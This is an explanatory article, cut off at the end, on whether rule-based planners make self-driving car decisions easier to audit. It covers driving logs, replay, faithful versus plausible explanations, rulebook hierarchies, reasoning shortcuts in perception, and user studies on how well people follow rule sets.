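# Rule-based components in self-driving cars: whether they make decisions easier to audit, what they cost in performance, and how explanations are scored

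## What does it mean to audit a driving decision?

A self-driving car's software turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into steering, acceleration and braking. Engineers write some of that software as explicit rules, such as "stop if the light is red". Other parts are neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose internal numbers, often many millions of them, come from training on recorded or simulated driving. A person can read a rule but can't read a network in the same way, so many engineers and researchers argue that a car should make decisions at least partly by rules. Outsiders could then check those decisions after a crash or a complaint.

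An auditor takes one driving decision, such as a sudden stop, and tries to establish from records what happened inside the software, whether the decision was sound, and, if it was not, who or what was at fault. How much rules help depends on where the software uses them and on what the auditor wants to find out.

### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually divide the software into four steps. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as a van 30 metres ahead, a lane marking or a red light. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's own path and speed. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines control as the step that converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Software with separate steps like these has a modular architecture.

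The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) distinguishes tactical functions, which include deciding whether to overtake or change lanes, from operational functions, the small corrections of steering and speed that hold a lane or avoid an imminent crash. This distinction matters for audits because people who ask why a car did something are usually asking about a tactical choice.

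Perception relies on neural networks almost everywhere, because nobody has found workable rules for recognising a van in an image. Designs differ most in planning. In a rule-based planner, explicit conditions, formulas and priorities determine every choice. A learned planner is a neural network that picks the path and speed. Hybrid planners combine the two. For example, a network might propose several paths, and a rule might reject any that pass too close to a pedestrian. Engineers train an end-to-end model as one system that turns sensor data into a planned path, instead of building each step separately. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce text as well as a driving action.

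The industry has been moving towards end-to-end designs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single neural network. The main reason it gives is the "long tail" of rare situations, which engineers can spend years writing rules for without ever covering them all.

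However, the label "end-to-end" covers a wide range of designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many such models keep structured intermediate outputs, such as maps of occupied space, and some keep safety filters. An auditor may therefore find something readable inside an end-to-end model. Even a fully rule-based planner takes its facts from a perception network, so an auditor may understand the rule "do not hit the van" without being able to tell why the network detected a van.

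### A car, a van and a log

In an invented example, a delivery van stands in a self-driving car's lane with its hazard lights flashing, on a street with one lane in each direction. The self-driving car stops six metres behind the van, waits for an oncoming car to pass, and then pulls round. It has a rule-based planner and keeps a full log. The planner's rules use predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the scene.

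| Step | Log entry at 14:02:10, car waiting | Log entry at 14:02:16, car pulling out |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Van 6 m ahead, stationary, hazard lights on; oncoming car 60 m away at 12 m/s | Van unchanged; no oncoming vehicle within 150 m |
| Prediction | Van stays put; oncoming car arrives in 5 s | Van stays put; oncoming lane free for at least 10 s |
| Planning | "Lane blocked": yes. "Oncoming lane free for 8 s": no. Rule applied: wait | "Lane blocked": yes. "Oncoming lane free for 8 s": yes. Rule applied: pass, leaving a 1 m gap |
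| Control | Brake on, speed zero | Steering left, light throttle, speed rising |

With a learned planner, the perception, prediction and control rows could look the same, but the planning row would hold the path the network selected and perhaps its scores for the paths it rejected, with no predicate or rule. An end-to-end model might leave the perception and prediction rows empty, or fill them with intermediate outputs. Those outputs have to be interpreted carefully, because the planning part of the network may also use internal signals that they leave out.

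Separate steps lose information too. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) notes that a perception module typically passes on only a box around each object and a type label. If a courier is about to step out from behind the van and the module passes on only "van, stationary", the planner cannot allow for the courier, and an auditor who has only the module's output will not learn that anyone was there.

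### Understanding the system and checking the decision

Auditability is how well an outsider can reconstruct, check and attribute a particular decision from records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends something similar for AI agents in general, that their decisions "remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". Interpretability, by contrast, is how well a person can understand the way a system reaches its decisions. A planner with twenty clear rules is easy to interpret, but nobody can audit its past decisions if the car keeps no log. With complete logs, an auditor can rerun a neural network's decision without understanding the network.

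A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that comes from something other than the process that made the decision, either afterwards or at the same time. It is faithful if it names what caused the decision, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader, whatever the cause was.

Suppose a language model writes messages for the passenger's screen, and while the car waits behind the van it displays "Waiting because a pedestrian may step out from behind the van." This explanation is plausible, since a careful human driver might well wait for that reason, but it is unfaithful. The planner waited because the oncoming lane would not be free for eight seconds, and its rules for passing a van contain no predicate about pedestrians. If an auditor removes the oncoming car from the log and reruns the planner, the car pulls out at once.

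Software tools for explaining networks face the same difficulty. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fidelity gap" in two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP. According to the survey, both fit a simpler model around a single output of the network. This model can be easy to read and still differ from the computation that produced the output. Researchers test an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the workings of the system, for example by changing the inputs, but they usually judge its plausibility by asking people. Omeiza and Kunze write in *Explainability*, a guide to explanations for autonomous vehicles, that driving researchers have mostly asked people.

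### Five tests of auditability

An auditor may want five things: a record of what the system perceived, a replay that reproduces the decision, the component responsible, what would have changed the decision, and a repair that someone can check. Guo and colleagues, who argue for combining neural networks with symbolic rules, include much of this list in their three demands of verification, traceability and correction. The five are listed separately here because a car can pass some and fail others.

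Ordinary cars already carry crash recorders, but these typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags (Chen and Hynd, 2025, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*). A collision with a pedestrian may therefore leave no record. Automated cars are to carry a different device, the data storage system for automated driving. It logs time-stamped flags that show whether the automated system was in control, asked a human to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. A trigger such as a collision also starts a more detailed recording. According to a working-group document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, this recording covers the vehicle's motion and sensor information.

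In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which make such a device compulsory (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two legal texts is still pending. Under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating states object within six months.

An investigator could use such a record to establish who or what was driving, but would learn much less about the van. An uneventful stop triggers no detailed recording, and none of the flags that Chen and Hynd list records why the planner chose a manoeuvre. A list of only the objects that the software detected would also leave out any object it missed. Camera images let an investigator compare what was on the street with what the software detected. One drafting proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also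 summarises, made images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after.

Manufacturers can log far more than regulators require, but *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) observes that logging uses computing power the car also needs for driving, so a fast-moving car may fail to capture every detail of an anomaly. Developers and administrators usually decide what goes into a log, and *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) warns that the entries may not help anyone find the cause of a system's behaviour.

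In a replay, the auditor feeds the recorded inputs back into the same software and checks whether it makes the same decision. Besides the sensor data, this requires the exact software version and whatever the system was holding in memory, such as a timer that counts how long a vehicle has stood still. Rules have little advantage here, because a trained network performs fixed arithmetic and will generally repeat its output if its inputs, version and settings are preserved, apart from small numerical differences between runs on some hardware. A successful replay shows that the log is complete enough to reproduce the decision, but not that the decision was good.

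An audit can also try to identify which part of the system was responsible for an error. Suppose the car had pulled out into the path of a motorcycle. Perception may have missed the motorcycle, prediction may have misjudged its speed, or the planner's eight-second threshold may have been too short. Separate logs for each step let an auditor distinguish these cases, which Kapse considers a main strength of modular designs. But Kapse also notes that a small mistake in perception can lead to a dangerous path two steps later, even when the planner followed its rules correctly.

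Responsibility for a driving decision can also involve several companies. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) describes a hypothetical inquiry into a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. The inquiry moves from the driver to the carmaker and then to the supplier of the vision model, which denies responsibility, arguing that its terms of use call for regular updates. To assign responsibility in such a case, auditors need to identify the faulty component and have a record of which version was running and who should have replaced it.

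Auditing a driving decision includes finding out what would have changed it. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts the questions people ask a car into types, including "why did you do X?", "why did you not do Y?" and "what would you do if Z?". With the rule-based planner, an auditor can answer all three from the log and the rule. For example, the car waited because the gap was five seconds, and it would have gone if the gap had been eight. With a learned planner, the auditor has to rerun the network many times with altered inputs, and the answers hold only for the alterations tried. A log of rejected plans, which the Singapore Consensus recommends for AI agents, narrows down which alterations to try.

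After finding a fault, an engineer wants to repair it and show that the repair works without causing new faults elsewhere. Guo and colleagues write that correcting a specific error in a purely neural system usually means retraining, which is expensive and can make the network lose abilities it had. Raising the threshold from eight seconds to ten, by contrast, changes one number that anybody can inspect. The change still needs testing, because the car might now wait behind the van for a long time on a busy street. A mathematical proof that covers every possible input can sometimes replace testing, but Guo and colleagues add that such proofs scale poorly to large networks.

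### Who is asking

Omeiza and colleagues divide the people who need explanations into end-users, technical staff, and a group of regulators, investigators and insurers. These groups need different levels of detail at different times, so an explanation system that works well for one can be useless to another.

An engineer wants all five tests in full technical detail and can spend days on a single failure. A safety driver, who sits at the wheel during trials and takes over when something goes wrong, has a second or two to take in an explanation, and so can use little more than "Waiting for oncoming car, then passing." The explanation has to arrive before the car moves, and it has to be faithful, because a driver who wrongly believes the car is waiting for a pedestrian will expect it to move at the wrong moment.

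Passengers mostly want reassurance or an explanation of something puzzling, such as why the car is waiting behind a van. The form of the explanation seems to matter. Omeiza and Kunze report a user study comparing several kinds of explanation, in which only the people who received "why not" explanations made more positive comments about trust afterwards. But passengers have no log to check an explanation against, so they are the most likely to be misled by one that is plausible but false.

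A crash investigator works backwards from one event, sometimes with no witness. Omeiza and colleagues cite the "Molly problem" from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone and nobody sees it. The investigator most needs the record, the replay and the part responsible, because liability depends on them. In Great Britain, as Chen and Hynd explain, a record that the automated system was in control would make the company authorised to answer for the vehicle legally liable, rather than the person inside. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a hypothetical car that also stores a justification for each action and a figure for the remaining risk, to help investigators decide which of two cars at a junction acted wrongly. The justification is evidence only if it is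 faithful to how the car actually made the decision.

Regulators rarely look at single decisions. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new UN rules rely less on tests with fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring once the cars are on the road. Regulators therefore need records they can compare across thousands of cars, and proof that a repair worked in all of them. Readable planner rules matter to regulators mainly when a manufacturer cites those rules as evidence in the safety case.

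## Why are rules said to be transparent when neural networks are not?

The argument for rules needs several steps, because being able to read a rule does not by itself help anyone judge what a car did. The strongest form of the argument is as follows.

1. To judge a driving decision, an outsider needs the reason for it: the facts about the scene that the software acted on, and the principle that led from those facts to the action.
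2. When a rule-based component decides, the reason is the rule that applied and the predicates that made it apply, because the software computes the decision from these and nothing else.
3. A person can read the rule and the predicates, and compare them with the scene and with traffic law.
4. When a learned planner decides, the software computes the decision from numerical weights, and no weight corresponds to a fact or principle that a person could check.
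5. Therefore an outsider can judge the decisions of a rule-based component but not those of a learned planner, and a car that has to answer to outsiders needs a rule-based component with the final say.

A car can use rules for some tasks and neural networks for others. In TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge* (2026), Ian Horrocks, a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford, accepts that perception has to be learned, but proposes rules as a "supervisory reasoning layer" that checks manoeuvres against traffic law before the car carries them out. Engineers could then trace decisions to rules, and could adapt a car to another country by changing the rules instead of retraining a network.

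Horrocks has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since the article's byline names him as co-founder of Oxford Semantic Technologies, which sells rule-based reasoning software. A month earlier, Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* reported that the company, which Samsung Electronics owns, was working with the car-software venture Ignite by Forvia Hella. Their product turns traffic laws into machine-readable rules and produces evidence that a self-driving car obeys them. An academic paper, Gilpin and Ilievski's *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, cites a post on Oxford Semantic Technologies' own blog for its claim that BMW uses a rule-based system of this kind.

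In *Addressing Ethical Challenges in Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) object to deep networks on ethical grounds, because engineers cannot find the root cause of a network's error and nobody can easily explain such an error in court. They too recommend a hybrid, which uses networks for perception and places explicit knowledge and goals above them.

### Three ways to decide by rule

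The simplest mechanism is an ordered list of IF-THEN rules. The software goes down the list and applies the first rule whose conditions all hold. For the street with the delivery van, a short list might read:

1. IF a pedestrian is in the lane within 20 m, THEN stop.
2. IF the traffic light ahead is red, THEN stop at the line.
3. IF the lane is blocked AND the oncoming lane is free for 8 s, THEN pass, leaving a 1 m gap.
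4. IF the lane is blocked, THEN wait.
5. OTHERWISE follow the lane at up to 50 km/h.

In the example log, the car would first wait under rule 4 and then pass under rule 3. The order of the rules matters as much as their wording. If an engineer swapped rules 3 and 4, the car would wait as long as the van stood there.

Researchers use similar rules in experiments. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives a set of these rules for dashcam images labeled with 21 yes-or-no concepts. Its rule for turning left lists conditions that permit the turn, such as a left lane or a green left-turn light, and conditions that forbid it, such as an obstacle or a solid line on the left. The car turns if at least one condition permits the turn and none forbids it.

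A hierarchy of rules compares whole paths instead of checking conditions one by one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the version used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule in a "rulebook" is a formula that gives every possible path a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for instance, can count the seconds a car spends above 45 km/h, so that a car that has to break the limit does so as briefly as possible. The rulebook also ranks the rules, and the software compares two paths by the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ.

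Suppose the van stands partly on the pavement, the oncoming lane is empty, and the car should keep 1 m away from obstacles. The clearance score is then max(0, 1 − smallest gap), in metres.

| Path | Stuck behind the van (1 = yes) | Clearance violation | Distance over the centre line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane, 0.4 m gap | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 |
| Cross the centre line, 1.1 m gap | 0 | 0 | 0.7 m |

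If the columns run from most to least important, the car rules out waiting first, because that is the only path that leaves it stuck. It then rules out squeezing past, which leaves less clearance than crossing the line, so it crosses the line. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the car squeezes past instead. Censi and colleagues found the same reversal when they ran their planner on a similar scene.

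The ranking can also determine what the car does when it cannot avoid a collision. In another of their experiments, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one of them coming towards the car in its own lane. At 9.5 m/s, with braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed about 13 m to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the longer path left more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse, the planner kept the car in its lane and it hit the oncoming vehicle. Anyone can read such a ranking and object to it. Censi and colleagues think public debate and regulation, not engineers, should determine the priorities for safety and liability.

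Temporal logic is a formal language for describing events over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) explains that it can express traffic rules precisely and measure how far a car keeps or breaks them. For the rule "always keep at least 4 m away", the margin is the smallest distance minus 4 m. If the car records distances of 8, 5 and 3 m, the margin is 3 − 4 = −1 m, so the car broke the rule by one metre. If the smallest distance had been 4.5 m, the margin would have been +0.5 m and the car would have kept the rule.

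Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine such margins with a ranking. With three rules, a path earns 4 points for keeping the top rule, 2 for the second and 1 for the third, and its rank is 8 minus the total. A path that keeps only the top rule gets rank 4, which is better than the rank 5 of a path that keeps only the other two. Many planners instead add up weighted scores for safety, comfort and progress. Veer and colleagues consider those sums harder to interpret. Without carefully chosen weights, a large gain in comfort can also outweigh a small loss of safety.

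### What a person can read in a network

An engineer can inspect every weight in a learned planner. One unit might multiply one input by 0.8 and another by −1.3, add 0.2, and pass on the result only if it is positive. With inputs of 6 and 5, the result is −1.5, so the unit passes on zero. An auditor can check this arithmetic, but it contains no statement such as "the oncoming car is too close", and in a deep network most inputs are the outputs of other units. Gros and colleagues illustrate the scale with GAIA-1, a model with over 9 billion weights from the British company Wayve, although they describe it as generating driving video, which makes it a poor example of a learned planner.

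Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three meanings of transparency in a model. The first is that a person can work through the whole model's calculations, from input to output, in a reasonable time. The second is that a person can understand each part, because every input, number and step has an intuitive meaning. The third is that a person understands the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

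Anyone can simulate the five-rule list above, but real systems are larger. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in production for a limited area, and estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Lipton argues that rule-based systems are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact network. How long a list people can follow in practice is an empirical question, but following one decision takes less work than understanding the whole system. If the twelfth rule of an ordered list of 200 applies, a crash investigator has to check only the first twelve. A regulator who wants to know how the car will behave in general has to consider all 200.

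The clearest advantage of rules is that their parts are easier to understand. "The oncoming lane is free for 8 s" means something by itself, whereas a neural network's weight of −1.3 doesn't. But Lipton also requires the inputs to be understandable.

A rule written by hand involves no training, whereas deep networks are trained with procedures that work well in practice but lack the mathematical guarantees available for simpler models. Rule-based systems can also involve training, though. Censi and colleagues suggest using driving data to learn some numbers, such as the minimum clearance, and some of the less important rules. A person could then read "keep 0.8 m away" without being able to tell why the number is 0.8.

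*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's scheme, but describes the third kind of transparency as a mathematical process that is fully open to scrutiny. A neural network with published weights would arguably meet that description. This is a good reason not to rely on openness alone, because an auditor can see the entire calculation and still not know why the network made a decision.

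Researchers also dispute whether neural networks are unreadable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who helped establish the view of networks as tangled black boxes, now holds that most of their neurons are readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees. Their dispute is about language models, but related work exists on driving. Zewe's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026), for example, describes a technique that explains a vehicle's behaviour in familiar concepts. The claim that a learned planner offers no checkable reason is therefore best read as describing planners as engineers usually build them, and it could become false.

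### Where the predicates come from

A rule is only as clear as its predicates, which normally come from a perception network whose weights are no easier to read than a learned planner's.

The network can attach the wrong meaning to a predicate while the car keeps making the right decisions. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. In their main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Engineers train the perception network only on whether the car should have stopped, without labels showing which images contain pedestrians or red lights.

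Suppose that for one image the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one is present is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92, so the car stops. Swapping the two numbers gives the same result. Training that rewards only the correct action therefore can't distinguish a network that recognises pedestrians from one that labels them as red lights.

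A car with this fault will correctly stop for a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights, but its explanation will falsely cite a red light, even though it comes straight from the rule. The fault becomes dangerous when engineers add an exception, for example that the car may proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency, the car will then drive on with a pedestrian in the road, because the predicate "pedestrian" is false.

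Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification. The rule and its predicates did produce the decision, but a predicate's name may not describe what the network responded to. Engineers can largely prevent this fault by labelling pedestrians and red lights in the training images, a method Marconato and colleagues describe as effective but expensive. Labelling does not stop ordinary errors, such as missing a pedestrian in the dark.

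Lawyers and engineers may also mean different things by the same word. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center raise this problem in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023). A rule about "vehicles" may match the text of the law exactly but still fail near rail vehicles, for example, if engineers trained the car's perception only on other kinds of vehicle.

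Explicit rules can still be useful. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images and text, on computer-generated traffic scenes with a fixed set of driving rules. Models trained end to end struggled to learn the rules from examples, but the same kind of training helped models recognise concepts such as red lights in unfamiliar images. This supports using networks to recognise the concepts and writing the rules explicitly. However, the test favours that design because the task was built on a fixed set of rules, and real traffic has no complete set that engineers could copy into the car.

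### Vague words, conflicts and gaps

Traffic law is the obvious source of rules, but legislators wrote it for people who can use their judgement. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". Westhofen and colleagues worked with a law firm and a carmaker to translate the German rules for motorway driving into logic. They produced 111 formal rules, but could formalise only 62% of the rules completely. The formal rules and their definitions needed more than 600 terms. About half of the terms they could not formalise were vague legal concepts, such as "to endanger".

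One German rule requires drivers, "generally", to leave enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The word allows for exceptions that nobody can list in full, such as driving in a convoy or moving off after a wait in traffic. Westhofen and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of the rule, one to identify cases in which a car has certainly kept it and one to identify cases in which a car has certainly broken it. In their illustration, the second version applies only to cars outside a convoy and above 10 m/s. If a car outside a convoy follows too closely at 8 m/s, the software can establish neither compliance nor violation, and a lawyer has to decide. This approach avoids claiming more precision than the law has, but it limits what a person can learn by comparing a car's rules with the law.

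Rules can also contradict each other. For the dashcam images with 21 concepts, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives the rules that a green light means "forward", that an obstacle means "stop", and that a stopping car does not go forward. If an obstacle lies in the road while the light is green, the car cannot obey all three. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can search for such clashes before a car drives. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes turning traffic rules into timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached, and running them side by side to find conflicts.

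Ranking rules resolves conflicts between them but also makes them interact. Censi and colleagues prove that an engineer can add a rule at the bottom of a rulebook without reversing any existing preference between two paths. This isn't guaranteed for a rule added higher up, where a new safety rule usually belongs. Such a rule may change the car's choices in scenes nobody considered, even though every rule remains as readable as before. Gros and colleagues concede that writing and maintaining a large rule base is slow, expensive and prone to error, and Gilpin and Ilievski list brittle rules among the limits of the approach they favour.

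A rule-based planner can also fail in situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Horrocks opens the case for rules with reports of a self-driving car that entered a taped-off crime scene in Harlesden, London, but a rule-based planner could make the same mistake. If perception does not count police tape as blocking the lane, a planner using the five-rule list above would apply rule 5 and follow the lane at up to 50 km/h. To prevent this, an engineer would have had to anticipate police tape or write a more general rule that covers it.

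### From the rule to the path

With an ordered list, the rule that applies fully determines the action. A hierarchy only ranks paths, and other software has to find them. Censi and colleagues treat this search as a black box.

According to Veer and colleagues, planning with N ranked rules can require solving up to 2^N optimisation problems, or 32,768 for 15 rules. Their planner uses a faster method. It generates 7,776 rough paths, picks the one that scores best under the hierarchy, and improves it step by step. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee the best possible path. If the car breaks a rule it could have kept, an auditor can see from the hierarchy that the path was bad, but has to examine the search to find out why the planner did not find a better one.

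Suppose a learned planner proposes to pass the van, and a supervising rule layer approves because the oncoming lane is free for eight seconds. The rule explains why the car was allowed to pass, but not why the network proposed passing then, at that speed and on that line. If the layer blocks the manoeuvre, the rule fully explains the refusal. TechRadar's article calls for companies to "explain exactly why a system behaved the way it did", and a supervisory layer makes that possible for the manoeuvres it forbids but not for most of the driving it permits.

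### Finding the predicate that failed

Defenders of rules can accept most of these objections and reply that a rule still lets an auditor see which predicate failed. Marconato and colleagues, who have done much to expose reasoning shortcuts, say one benefit of combining rules with networks is that users can inspect the predicates, trace a decision back to them and supply corrections.

The reply works well for the car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights. Its log reads "red light: yes, pedestrian: no", while the camera image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, so an auditor can find the error from a single stop without understanding the perception network. The log would be useful even for the drive into the crime scene. It would show that only the default rule had applied, so the auditor would know that either the rules did not cover the scene or perception had failed to report the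 tape.

To find a wrong predicate, the auditor needs the camera image or some other independent record, and a reason to look. A car that stops correctly for the wrong reason attracts no complaints, so the error may stay hidden until an emergency exception makes it dangerous. Even when the auditor knows which predicate failed, engineers still have to examine the network or its training data to learn why the network got it wrong.

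Part of the benefit comes from modular design rather than from rules, since a modular car with a learned planner can also log "pedestrian: no". But an auditor can't tell from that log whether the entry affected the car's path. With the five-rule list, the auditor can tell that it did, because rule 1 would have stopped the car if the entry had been "yes". The auditor can also rule out the colour of the van, because no rule mentions it.

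## Can people follow a rule set well enough to check it?

An auditor has to follow the rules behind one decision to find the predicate that failed, while a regulator who approves a planner has to judge the whole rule set. In studies that measured how well people use rules, participants generally managed to apply a short set to one case. They did much worse when they had to say what would change the result or whether a whole rule set was safe.

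None of these experiments used driving tasks. The participants dealt with mushrooms, insulin doses, the diets of imaginary aliens and a computer game. (An experiment on a system called CW-Net did involve drivers, but it explained a learned planner and gave nobody a rule set to check.)

The experiments also measure different things. Some researchers ask people which format they prefer or whether they feel they understand the system. Others test whether people can predict the system's behaviour or correct its mistakes, and only these tests are directly relevant to auditing.

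### Applying rules to one case

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran six online experiments. They recruited 900 people and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed.

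The rule sets had two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about a second to the answer time, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Neither extra lines nor new concepts had a significant effect on accuracy. The "what if" questions were the hardest. In the experiments on length, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer than plain predictions, and people got more of them wrong.

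Participants answered faster when a rule spelled out its conditions in place than when it used a name defined on another line, even though spelling them out made the rule longer. This matters for driving because a planner's rules contain many such names, like "lane blocked". Shortening the rules by naming more predicates could therefore make them slower to follow.

Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they suspect this is why complexity slowed participants down without making them less accurate. A safety driver, unlike a crash investigator, can't take the extra time.

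Larger models can also make people's answers less accurate. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, gave people the same kind of problem in several formats. According to the summary in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), the inexperienced participants were slower, less confident and less often right with larger models. The participants also found it considerably harder to answer logical questions about a model, such as those needed to validate it, than to classify a single case.

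More recently, *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared rules with numerical weights. In the experiment, 340 people predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some learned from a decision tree, which arranges IF-THEN rules as branches, some from a list of weights to multiply and add, and the rest from a mixture. Guessing would have been right half the time.

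| Correct predictions | Tree visible | Tree hidden | Comparison with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% with weights visible |
| Wines | 74.8% | 63.9% | 72.3% with weights hidden |

People did better with rules than with weights for the mushrooms, where the attributes combined in less regular ways. For the wines, they remembered the weights better than the decision tree. A safety driver has to remember the rules, while an auditor can look them up.

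Participants did badly when they had to change one attribute so that the network would give the other answer. For the wines, they succeeded in 26.8% of attempts with rules and 43.6% with weights. This result is a poor guide to rule-based planners, though, because the rules in a planner make the decision, while the tree in this study only approximated the network. Rawshan and colleagues chose cases in which the tree and the network agreed 90% of the time, so a person could follow the tree correctly and still fail to change the network's answer.

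Both online studies probably overestimate how well the general public can follow a rule set. Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check, and Lage and colleagues dropped more than half of their recruits.

### Order and layout

In an ordered list, such as the five rules for the street with the delivery van, most rules have conditions that their wording leaves out. Rule 4 reads "IF the lane is blocked, THEN wait", but the reader has to supply three more conditions: no pedestrian is in the lane within 20 m, the light is not red, and the oncoming lane is not free for eight seconds.

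Lage and colleagues cite an experiment in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from unordered rules than from an ordered list. The 47 participants, students on a data-mining course, wrote descriptions of typical patients from rules for diagnosing diseases. With unordered rules, 81% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 17% with an ordered list. A correct description took under two minutes with unordered rules and more than six with the list. A common mistake with the ordered list was to forget what the earlier rules had already excluded. The gap was smaller on true-or-false questions, where 97% of answers were correct with unordered rules and 82% with the list. Different algorithms had produced the two sets of rules, so order was not the only difference between them.

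The unordered set in that experiment left about 13% of patients without a matching rule, and some of its rules overlapped. A car has to do something in every scene, so engineers would need to give a planner with unordered rules a default action and a way to choose between rules that disagree. These additions would bring back some of the ordering.

A decision table avoids the hidden conditions by giving each combination its own row. Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with trees or rules, and also preferred them. The five rules fit into a small table:

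| Pedestrian in lane within 20 m | Light red | Lane blocked | Oncoming lane free for 8 s | Action | Situations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Any | Stop | 8 |
| No | Yes | Any | Any | Stop at the line | 4 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Pass | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | No | Wait | 1 |
| No | No | No | Any | Follow the lane | 2 |

Four yes-or-no predicates give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible situations, and the last column adds up to 16, so the table covers every one.

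### From 16 situations to a million

Each additional predicate doubles the number of situations, so 20 predicates produce 2^20 = 1,048,576 situations. Checking one every ten seconds would take a person about 2,900 hours, or eight hours every day for about a year.

This overstates the work somewhat. Some combinations can't occur, such as a light that is both red and green, and a single row can cover many situations, as the top row of the table does. But a reader who uses these shortcuts must be sure that the rules don't interfere with each other. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and the 200 rules that Censi and colleagues thought a place like Massachusetts would need form 19,900. Some conflicts appear only when three or more rules apply together.

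Suppose an engineer swaps rules 2 and 3, so that the rule for passing the van comes before the rule for red lights. Each rule still makes sense by itself, and the car behaves as before in 15 of the 16 situations. In the remaining one, where the light is red, the lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is free, the car now runs the red light to overtake the van. A careful reader might notice this mistake with four predicates, but with 20 it could affect a handful of situations among a million.

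### Judging a whole specification

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults on this harder job, using specifications in signal temporal logic, a kind of temporal logic that can express limits on quantities and times. The specifications constrained a team of simulated robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win, whether some plan that satisfied it could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

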